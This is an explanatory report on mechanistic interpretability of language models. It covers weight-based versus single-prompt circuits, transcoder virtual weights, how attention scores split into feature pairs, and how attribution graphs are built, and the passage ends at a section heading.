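# Global and instance circuits: reading a language model's weights and tracing a single prompt

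## What a circuit is and the two ways to draw one

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that then stay the same for every text. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text are called activations, and they change with each text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. They usually do this with a circuit, which is a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges are influences of one part on another.

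A researcher can draw such a graph from the weights, in which case it holds for every input. They can also run the model on one prompt and draw the parts that affected the answer. Papers use the word "circuit" for both graphs, and also for a graph made by pooling many prompts. A researcher can easily establish something about one of these graphs and then report it as a fact about another.

### Inside a transformer

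Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

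$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. A component in layer 2 can therefore act on one in layer 9 directly, and this is why circuits contain edges that skip layers. One complication is a rescaling step called layer normalisation, but on a given input it amounts to little more than multiplying the stream by a constant.

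Two kinds of component do the writing. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, then copies a transformed version of the information at those positions to the current one. The division of attention depends on the prompt, but the transformation is a fixed matrix. Researchers call the weights that determine the attention the QK circuit and the weights that determine what is copied the OV circuit.

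A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called its neurons. It then passes each neuron through a nonlinear function, the simplest of which sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities.

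### Features and superposition

Many neurons have no single meaning, which makes them hard to use as the nodes of a circuit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a particular mixture of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations, that stands for one property of the input or output.

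InceptionV1 also contains a clue to why neurons end up with several meanings. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A later layer can still tell the car and dog signals apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks trained on synthetic data stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active, but this caused interference, in which one feature leaks into another. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and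 colleagues, 2026) stresses, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If features do overlap, a sparse autoencoder can help separate them. It is a second network that rebuilds an activation vector $h$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. This describes what the vector contains, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, again through a few active features, so that it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, inspected 50 random features of each kind in a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which were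 which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, so in this small sample the transcoder's features were no less interpretable.

### How the definition loosened

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them, using the original network's own weights. In their main example, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects simple curves feeds a more sophisticated curve detector through a 5×5 grid of weights. The positive weights in the grid lie along the shape of the curve. Early units tuned to the opposite orientation connect through negative weights. The later unit therefore fires when early units detect pieces with the right orientation at each point along the curve. Olah and colleagues then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own description, and it behaved much like the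 original. They could not explain the role of a long tail of smaller weights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series of articles, likens a network's weights to the machine code of a compiled program, the thing one ultimately wants to understand.

Transformers made it harder to read circuits from the weights, because the path between two features may run through attention heads, whose patterns depend on the prompt, or through MLP layers, whose response to one feature depends on which other features are present. Many researchers turned to experiments instead. In an ablation, they remove a component, or replace its output with a neutral value, and see what happens to the answer. In patching, they replace the output with the value it had on a different prompt.

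The standard exercise uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The researcher also runs a corrupted version that lacks the cue, say with a third name in place of the second "John". They copy one component's value from the corrupted run into the normal run and measure how far the logit for "Mary" falls relative to the logit for "John". A large fall means the component is important. Doing this for every edge is slow, because direct patching takes two runs of the model per edge and even a small model has many edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 Small. A faster method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Both methods score each edge separately, but the effect of corrupting two edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

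The definition of a circuit has changed with research practice. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), circuits began as connections between features, and later work extended the term to connections between the outputs of whole transformer components. Researchers also choose the level of detail. In the framework of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the nodes can be entire heads and MLP layers, the separate parts of a head, or single neurons. In the test described in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the researcher ablates every connection outside the circuit, and the behaviour should survive. By 2026, the definition no longer mentioned weights. Barez and colleagues defined a circuit as any subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly contribute to a behaviour, with edges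 for the flow of information.

An edge in the curve detector is a number stored in the network, whereas an edge in a patched circuit is usually an effect measured on certain prompts with a certain replacement value. With other prompts, the edge may vanish even though the model's weights haven't changed.

### Three different objects

In a neural network, "circuit" can mean the connections that the weights make possible, the connections used on one input, or the connections used most across many inputs. These differ in the same way as a road map, which shows every street a car could take, a record of the streets one car took, and a traffic survey showing which streets carried the most cars.

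A global circuit, such as the curve detector, is a graph whose connections come from learned weights and are the same for every input. Transcoders make a similar graph possible in a language model, because each connection between two of their features splits into a fixed weight and an activation that varies with the prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) says transcoders support both maps derived from weights and graphs of single prompts.

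An instance circuit contains the components and connections that mattered on one particular input. Wu and Barez build theirs from the model's own heads and MLP layers. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they found that circuits with only 1.3% of a small Llama model's connections recovered, on average, about 60% of its performance on a question. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts, so they replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders and build their graphs from features. This gives more detail, but the modified model may reach the same answer by a different route from the original.

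A task circuit pools instance results over a dataset of prompts that someone has chosen to represent one task. The usual way to pool is to average. For an edge $e$ and a dataset $D$, the score is

$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big(L\big(M(q \mid e \leftarrow e')\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big),$$

where $M(q)$ is the model's output on prompt $q$, $L$ measures performance (for instance, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John"), and $e \leftarrow e'$ means that the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The researcher then keeps the edges with the strongest scores. With a single prompt in $D$ the same formula scores an instance circuit.

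*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) pools by vote instead. It gives each of 1,000 prompts its own circuit, made of the components that score highest on that prompt, and builds the task circuit from the components that appear in at least a set share of those circuits. Voting and averaging can give different results. Suppose one component has an effect of 5 on 100 of the prompts and none on the other 900, while another has an effect of 0.5 on all 1,000. Both average 0.5, but a vote with a 90% threshold excludes the first and may well keep the second.

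Pooling has the advantage of suppressing noise. Wu and Barez compared circuits limited to 1,000 edges of GPT-2 Small on sentences of the Mary-and-John kind. The task circuit recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the dataset, whereas circuits found by the same method for single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute part of the gap to noisy gradients, which averaging smooths out. But averaging also smooths out real differences between prompts, and one can't tell from the averaged graph which of the two has been lost. Reading the graph as the mechanism for the task therefore means assuming that the model has a single circuit for that task and that enough samples will find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) lists several earlier studies that rely on this assumption, and disputes it.

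### "Local" and "global"

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "local" and "global" differently, to describe how far a circuit extends through the network. Its local circuits end at an intermediate feature. In one from GPT-2 Small, an opening-bracket feature activates a feature that is active inside square brackets, and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it. Its global circuits run all the way to the logits, like the one that produces "Mary". Ge and colleagues isolate both kinds on given inputs, so both are instance circuits as defined above.

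Wu and Barez classify circuits by how many prompts they cover, calling a circuit for a task global and a circuit for one query local. A global circuit in this sense depends on the choice of dataset. The survey by Barez and colleagues makes the same distinction between "capability" and "query-level" discovery. Both kinds of discovery start from prompts, so a graph read from the weights fits neither very well.

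This report's usage is closest to that of Ameisen and colleagues, whose "global weights" are the same for all prompts and whose "local replacement model" is a version of the network rebuilt around one prompt. Here, "global" means the same for every input, regardless of size, so a global circuit may join just two features. A graph of one prompt is an instance circuit, no matter how much of the network it spans.

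### What one graph can reveal about another

Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of why the distinction matters. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate a later feature. We cannot tell from that prompt alone whether a feature for English surnames would have worked as well, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some prompts where the Polish feature is active. The weights provide evidence on both questions, but a large weight does not guarantee that the model ever uses the connection, since some large weights are only by-products of superposition.

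Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups. They describe graphs of single prompts as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes x + y. They suggest that future methods might merge the graphs of many prompts, which would produce a task circuit and bring in the assumption that goes with one. A trace of 57 + 39 must reveal something about the weights the model uses for addition, but it is unclear how much. It is also unclear how well those weights would predict the trace for 36 + 59, or whether a graph averaged over a thousand sums describes how the model computes any one of them.

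## How one connection divides into a fixed part and a prompt-dependent part

A trace of one prompt reveals more about the weights when each edge splits into two factors, a number fixed by the weights and an activation that depends on the prompt. An edge between two transcoder features at the same position in the text is the product of these two factors. Edges between sparse autoencoder features cannot be split this way when an MLP layer lies between them, and edges through attention heads can be split only partly.

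### Why the split fails for sparse autoencoders

Suppose one autoencoder feature, with activation $z$, sits just before an MLP layer, and a second feature, with activation $z'$, reads the layer's output $y$. A standard measure of the first feature's influence on the second is its activation times a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

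The activation $z$ obviously varies with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the gradient does too, because $\partial y/\partial z$ runs through the layer's neurons. Take neurons that set negative values to zero. A neuron that is off passes nothing on, so the gradient is a sum over the neurons that happen to be on:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = \sum_{n\ \text{on}} u_n v_n,$$

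where $u_n$ is the strength with which the first feature feeds neuron $n$, and $v_n$ is the strength with which neuron $n$ feeds the second feature. The $u_n$ and $v_n$ are fixed. The list of neurons that are on is not, since it depends on everything else in the residual stream at that point.

Suppose one feature connects to another through two neurons. The first feature feeds both neurons with strength 1, and the neurons feed the second feature with strengths 1 and −1, respectively. The connection has strength 1 if only the first neuron is on and −1 if only the second is on. If both are on, their effects cancel. No single number therefore describes the connection across prompts. One could average its strength over many prompts, but as Dunefsky and colleagues note, the average doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

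This is why a single patching result established so little in the Polish-surname example. The experiment measures the feature's effect with the neurons in the state that one prompt produced, and another sentence, with a Polish surname or an English one, may put them in a different state. Repeating the experiment on more prompts reduces the uncertainty but never produces a connection that one could look up for a new prompt.

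### The transcoder result

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e$ determines what makes the feature active, and its decoder vector $d$ is what the feature adds to the stream when it is active. A feature $j$ in a later layer has the activation

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $x$ is the stream that enters its layer, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. Because the stream is a running total, a transcoder that stands in for an earlier MLP layer simply adds $\sum_i z_i d_i$ to it, plus a constant. The dot product with $e_j$ distributes over the sum:

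$$e_j \cdot \sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

So the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

$$c_{i \to j} = \underbrace{z_i}_{\text{varies with the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{same for every prompt}}.$$

The dot product is the virtual weight. You can compute it from the trained transcoders without running the language model. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features each write to several later layers. The virtual weight is then the dot product of $e_j$ with the sum of the decoder vectors that feature $i$ writes before layer $j$ reads the stream.

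In the autoencoder case, the edge has to pass through the neurons that lie between the two features. A transcoder also has a nonlinear function, but it avoids the problem because the function acts inside each feature, after all the contributions have been added up. Only addition happens on the way from one feature to the next. Ge and colleagues call the result "edge invariance". They infer that if the main contributor to a feature appears again in a new prompt, the feature can largely be expected to be active again, unless new features with negative connections are also present.

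The derivation assumes that the target feature is active and leaves out its constant. It also treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which Dunefsky and colleagues estimate on each prompt from the length of the stream vector before and after the step. That multiplier varies, but it is the same for every feature that writes directly to the stream at that position, so it does not change their ranking. A more serious condition is that the transcoder must be a good copy of the MLP layer, because the split is exact for the transcoder but only as accurate as the copy for the original model. The formula also covers only direct effects. If feature $i$ activates a third feature that in turn activates $j$, that influence passes through the third feature's ReLU, and no fixed number describes it.

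### De-embeddings

The source of a contribution need not be a feature. Every token enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding, which goes into the same sum as everything else. If $W_E$ is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, the product

$$W_E^{\top} e_j$$

is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, and each number is the amount that token would add directly to feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding. For one first-layer feature of GPT-2 Small, the tokens at the top of the list were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, and the researchers could label the feature without looking at any text on which it was active.

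We can partly answer the question about Polish and English surnames by using de-embeddings for the early features and virtual weights for the later connections. In a case study, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a seventh-layer feature whose two strongest fixed connections from the first transcoder came from a feature for Eastern European surnames and a feature for English surnames. These weights suggest that either kind of surname would help activate the seventh-layer feature, which a patching experiment on a single Polish name could not have shown.

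A de-embedding, like a virtual weight, leaves out the effects of the layers in between. For a first-layer feature, that omits only one layer of attention. For a feature near the end of the network, a token may act almost entirely through intermediate features, so its direct effect may be a poor guide to its total effect.

### When weights and attributions disagree

Suppose two features, A and B, feed the same target. A's virtual weight is 0.2 and B's is 1.5.

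| Source | Fixed weight | Activation on prompt one | Contribution on prompt one | Activation on prompt two | Contribution on prompt two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

B's connection to the target has a much larger weight than A's. On prompt one, A still contributes more because it is much more active. On prompt two, A contributes nothing and B contributes 6. Someone who traced only prompt one would correctly list A as the main cause of the target's activity on that prompt, and someone who read only the weights would correctly list B as the stronger input.

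A trace of one prompt lets us recover the exact weights on connections from active features, but no others. In the example, dividing A's contribution on prompt one by its activation gives the weight, 0.2. On prompt two, A is inactive, so its contribution would be zero whatever the weight was. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, an average of 88 features out of 10 million were active on a token, so a single prompt reveals only a tiny fraction of the fixed graph.

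A contribution also differs from the effect of an ablation, because the table lists inputs to the target before its threshold is applied, while an ablation experiment measures the target's output. If the target has a constant of −3, its inputs on prompt one add up to 3.5 and leave an activation of 0.5. Removing A brings the total, including the constant, to −1.5, and removing B brings it to −1, so the target switches off in both cases. Either ablation therefore lowers the activation by 0.5, although A contributed 2 and B contributed 1.5.

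### Carrying the split through an attention head

So far both features have been at the same position in the text. If they are at different positions, the connection runs through attention heads. Let $A^h_{ts}$ be the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to position $s$ when it writes to position $t$, and let $W^h_{OV}$ be the head's fixed output-value (OV) matrix. If feature $i$ is active at position $s$ and feature $j$ reads the stream at position $t$, the contribution through this head is

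$$c^h_{i \to j} = \underbrace{z_i(s)}_{\text{activation}} \times \underbrace{A^h_{ts}}_{\text{share of attention}} \times \underbrace{(e_j^{\top} W^h_{OV}\, d_i)}_{\text{same for every prompt}}.$$

If feature B is on an earlier token and acts on the target through an attention head, two of the three factors in its contribution depend on the prompt. These are B's activation and the share of attention the head gives to B's token. The third factor is the strength of the path from B through the head to the target, which is fixed at 1.5 in this example. With the same weights and B's activation at 4, the contribution is 5.4 when the share is 0.9 and 0.6 when the share is 0.1.

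The fixed factor can still be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a later year. Earlier work had linked this behaviour to MLP layer 10 and one attention head in layer 9. They ran all 100 versions of the prompt and picked the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most. Then, without using the prompts, they found the first-layer features with the strongest fixed paths to those features through the layer-9 head. The de-embeddings of these first-layer features had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. They found this somewhat unexpected, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The relevant inputs could therefore be found from the fixed paths, although the researchers had used prompts to choose the layer-10 features and already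 knew which head to examine.

Ge and colleagues traced a simpler case in the same model. One feature is active inside square brackets, and an opening-bracket feature feeds it, mostly through a single head in layer 1. The opening-bracket feature supplied about 104% of the target's activation at the first tokens inside the bracket, and 314% at a token after a nested pair of brackets had closed. The figures can exceed 100% because a closing-bracket feature makes a negative contribution through the same head. The fixed path determines the sign of each contribution, and the share of attention and the upstream feature's activation determine its size.

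When the two features are many layers apart, information can pass between them through one head or through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between. Each chain has its own fixed strength and its own product of attention shares. A connection between two tokens therefore has many fixed weights instead of one, and the prompt determines how they mix. Ameisen and colleagues leave these paths out of their basic global weights, which cover only the direct route along the residual stream.

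### Where the attention comes from

The shares of attention also come from fixed weights, but in a less convenient way. The head first computes a raw score for each pair of positions,

$$S^h_{ts} = x_t^{\top} W^h_{QK}\, x_s,$$

where $W^h_{QK}$ is the query-key matrix, and $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the streams at the token that receives information and the token that supplies it. (Most models also divide by a constant.) These are called the query side and the key side. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all the available positions. The matrix never changes, but it acts on two vectors that both depend on the prompt, and the share that one token gets also depends on the scores of all the others.

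In a small enough model, one can learn a lot from these matrices anyway. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this kind, each head acts directly on token embeddings, apart from information about position. They could therefore multiply each head's matrices by the embeddings to get two tables. For each pair of tokens, the query-key table gives how strongly the first attracts attention from the second. The output-value table gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they searched for the largest ones.

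Together, the tables describe three-token patterns. If "keep" appeared earlier, a head may raise the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in", and of "bay" when it is "at". A head that learned both phrases must also make mistakes, raising "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because the output-value table has no entry for the current token. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights. A global circuit can support this kind of prediction well, because it follows from the head's structure and holds for every prompt in which the head attends to "keep".

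Elhage and colleagues also looked for a way to summarise a whole table. A head that copies tokens should raise the probability of whatever it attends to, so its output-value table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning that certain mixtures of tokens increase their own probability. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. They note that the test is imperfect, since a head's matrix can have only positive eigenvalues while the head still lowers the probability of some of the tokens it attends to. In the query-key tables, an entry for the current token "in" cannot be compared directly with an entry for "at", because softmax compares scores only within one query.

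In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer act on a stream that the first layer has already changed. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, now known as induction heads, whose keys depend on its output. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that came after it last time and raises that token's probability. If this account is right, the combined query-key matrix should match tokens with themselves and the output-value matrix should copy. All the induction heads scored extremely high on measures of both properties. They also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which don't resemble ordinary text.

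Here the weights supported a general claim about an algorithm. But the calculation includes the first-layer head's attention pattern, which is nearly the same on every prompt only because that head attends by position. We can't rely on a nearly constant pattern for a head that attends by meaning in a model with MLP layers.

### What freezing attention hides

The usual way to set this problem aside is to run the model on a prompt, record every head's shares of attention, and treat them as constants. Elhage and colleagues proposed this for their attention-only models, where it makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues do the same, as do Ameisen and colleagues when they assemble edges into a graph of a whole prompt. The graph then shows what each head carried from one token to another, but doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

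Sometimes the only interesting part is why an attention head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a prompt that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the first mention connect straight to the output "Sally". The graph is correct, but it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It doesn't show that the head attended to this token because "Aunt" came before it, although Elhage and colleagues had explained the same behaviour in a two-layer model four years earlier.

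The second failure is worse because nobody had a ready explanation for what the graph leaves out. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and to the letter "B" itself. The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other years. Looking further by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that these features matter. They suspect that attention is the crucial part of the computation on many kinds of prompts, and they consider their graphs of little help in those cases.

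Freezing also affects the experiments researchers use to check a graph. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen when they suppress or amplify a feature, so these experiments miss any effect that works by redirecting attention. Feature B, for example, has an activation of 4, a share of 0.9 and a contribution of 5.4. Halving B with attention frozen halves the contribution to 2.7. But if B also made the head attend to that token, halving B in the unfrozen model might lower the share to 0.5, and the contribution would be 1.5. The frozen result would match the graph, and both would understate how much the model depends on B.

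### Attributing attention to pairs of features

One can open up the score in much the same way as an MLP edge. Write the streams at the two positions as sums of active features with directions $d_a$ and $d_b$, and multiply out:

$$S^h_{ts} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \underbrace{z_a(t)\,z_b(s)}_{\text{varies with the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_a^{\top} W^h_{QK}\, d_b)}_{\text{same for every prompt}} + \text{terms for constants and errors}.$$

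The fixed part is now one number for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. If that number is 0.1 and the activations are 5 and 4, the pair adds 2 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing, however large the number is.

The idea goes back at least to early 2024, when *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* applied it to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Ge and colleagues then used it to explain an induction head in GPT-2 Small. Their prompt contains "WebM" near the start and ends at a second "Web", after which the model should predict "M". A feature for "M" in the first layer supplied 35% of the activation of the feature that promotes the answer, and seven more features supplied another 33%, mostly through a single head. To see why this head attended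 to the first "M", they ranked the feature pairs that contributed to its attention score. In the top pairs, a "Web" feature on the current token matched a feature on "M" that marks the previous token as "Web". That second feature came mainly from a head in layer 2 that attends to the previous token. The account Elhage and colleagues had given for whole heads therefore also held for individual features.

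*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) returns to both prompts on which frozen attention failed. Besides splitting scores into feature pairs, the researchers compute how much each head contributed to each edge, so that they know which heads to explain. For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads searched both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of only the heads that contributed most to the connection between the two tokens, between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They believe they needed to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze all the other heads, fewer than half as many changes had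 the same effect.

This mechanism is richer than the one in the two-layer model, where the head only matched "Aunt" with "Aunt". Both kinds of match occur in a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue". A "Mary" feature on the current token matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Kamath and colleagues saw little interaction between the two kinds. They also call even this picture a dramatic simplification, since many other pairs contribute to the score.

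On the multiple-choice prompt, they found that certain heads always tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more when the context calls for a choice between options. They suppressed the feature on the tokens of option B and injected it on those of A or C, and they report that the effects on the model's answer supported this mechanism. The graph still has a gap one step earlier, in how the "correct answer" feature is computed. That feature seems to depend on features for the end of the war and for 1945 as the year it ended, but the inputs from other tokens are lost in error terms, the part of the activations that the dictionary of features fails to reconstruct.

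Kamath and colleagues' most surprising result concerns a question for which frozen graphs had not suggested any particular hypothesis. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, the model answers "No". One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads in the "yellow" prompt, the answer flipped to "No". The same heads seemed to separate right sums from wrong ones, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

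Kamath and colleagues followed up a finding about individual prompts by examining the weights. They computed the eigenvalues of the heads' query-key matrices, without using any features or prompts. The eigenvalues were mostly positive for the heads that respond to a fit and mostly negative for those that respond to a clash. This is independent evidence that the heads do something general, and it is stronger than another traced prompt would have been. It doesn't establish what range of facts the heads can check, a question the researchers leave open. Elsewhere they caution that their labels for heads describe a role on the prompt under study, and that the same heads probably play other roles on other text.

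### The cost of explaining attention

Counting pairs takes a lot of computation. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score for that pair of tokens has 10,000 terms. The fixed graph is much larger, because a dictionary of a million features has a trillion ordered pairs per head. Ameisen and colleagues foresaw this problem, and also that a model may spread one attentional function across several heads, in which case explaining each head alone could mislead. In many current models, a pair of features also has a different fixed strength at each distance between the two tokens, because the query-key transformation rotates with that distance.

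The method also leaves softmax unexplained. The feature pairs account for the raw score of one token, but a token's share of attention depends on how its score compares with the others. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may therefore require explaining why it attended less to every other word. The method gives scores for those words, including negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important ones by hand.

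To explain attention without searching through every chain of heads, Kamath and colleagues put features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence. They tried three ways of doing this and chose sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, because the other two let reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the attributions. The largest drawback is that edges through MLP layers then run between autoencoder features and lose the fixed weights that transcoders had provided, so their gradients again depend on which neurons are active. The researchers acknowledge that these attributions may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt at hand.

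Other researchers look for better units than pairs of dictionary features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts that a person can interpret. A head gives a high score when the query and key align within one of these parts, so researchers don't need to list every pair. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers with a large set of sparsely active heads. In a two-layer transformer, it also replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. This combination retains the fixed weights between features and also attributes attention scores to feature pairs. It produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour.

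## Tracing one prompt: how an attribution graph is built and checked

An attribution graph combines edges of this kind into an account of how a model produced its next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with an 18-layer research model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". They made up the organisation, so the model presumably computed the acronym instead of retrieving it from memory.

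### Training a substitute for the MLP layers

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If $a^k$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k},$$

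where $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that those features write at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. This is expensive, but a researcher only has to do it once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with two million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with five million features, they estimate 3,844 hours.

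The copy is imperfect. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many features and used more of them on each token.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with these estimates gives the replacement model. In this model, an error in an early layer changes the input to later features, so errors can accumulate. The largest 18-layer replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, so the 50% figure doesn't describe agreement on ordinary text. It also excluded every prompt that the original got wrong, so the test doesn't show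 whether the two models make the same mistakes.

### Matching the model on one prompt

The substitute model often gives a different answer from the original, so the researchers correct it for the prompt under study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, at every layer and token position. They add these differences back to the substitute as constants, called error terms. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values, so the graph can't explain how the attention patterns arose. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

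This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Suppose a layer computes $x^2$ and a transcoder has learned $3x$. At $x = 2$ the layer outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 6, so an error term of −2 makes them agree. At $x = 3$ the layer outputs 9, but the transcoder with the same error term gives 7. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match at $x = 2$, with an error term of 4.

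Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point. Here the right slope is 4, but the transcoder's is 3. Training is based on comparing outputs, so it constrains slopes only indirectly, yet slopes determine the effect of changing a feature.

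A better test of the transcoders is to leave the error terms out. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], does this as a separate check. It replaces all 32 MLPs with transcoders and compares the generated images with the original model's on 512 prompts.

### Drawing the edges backwards

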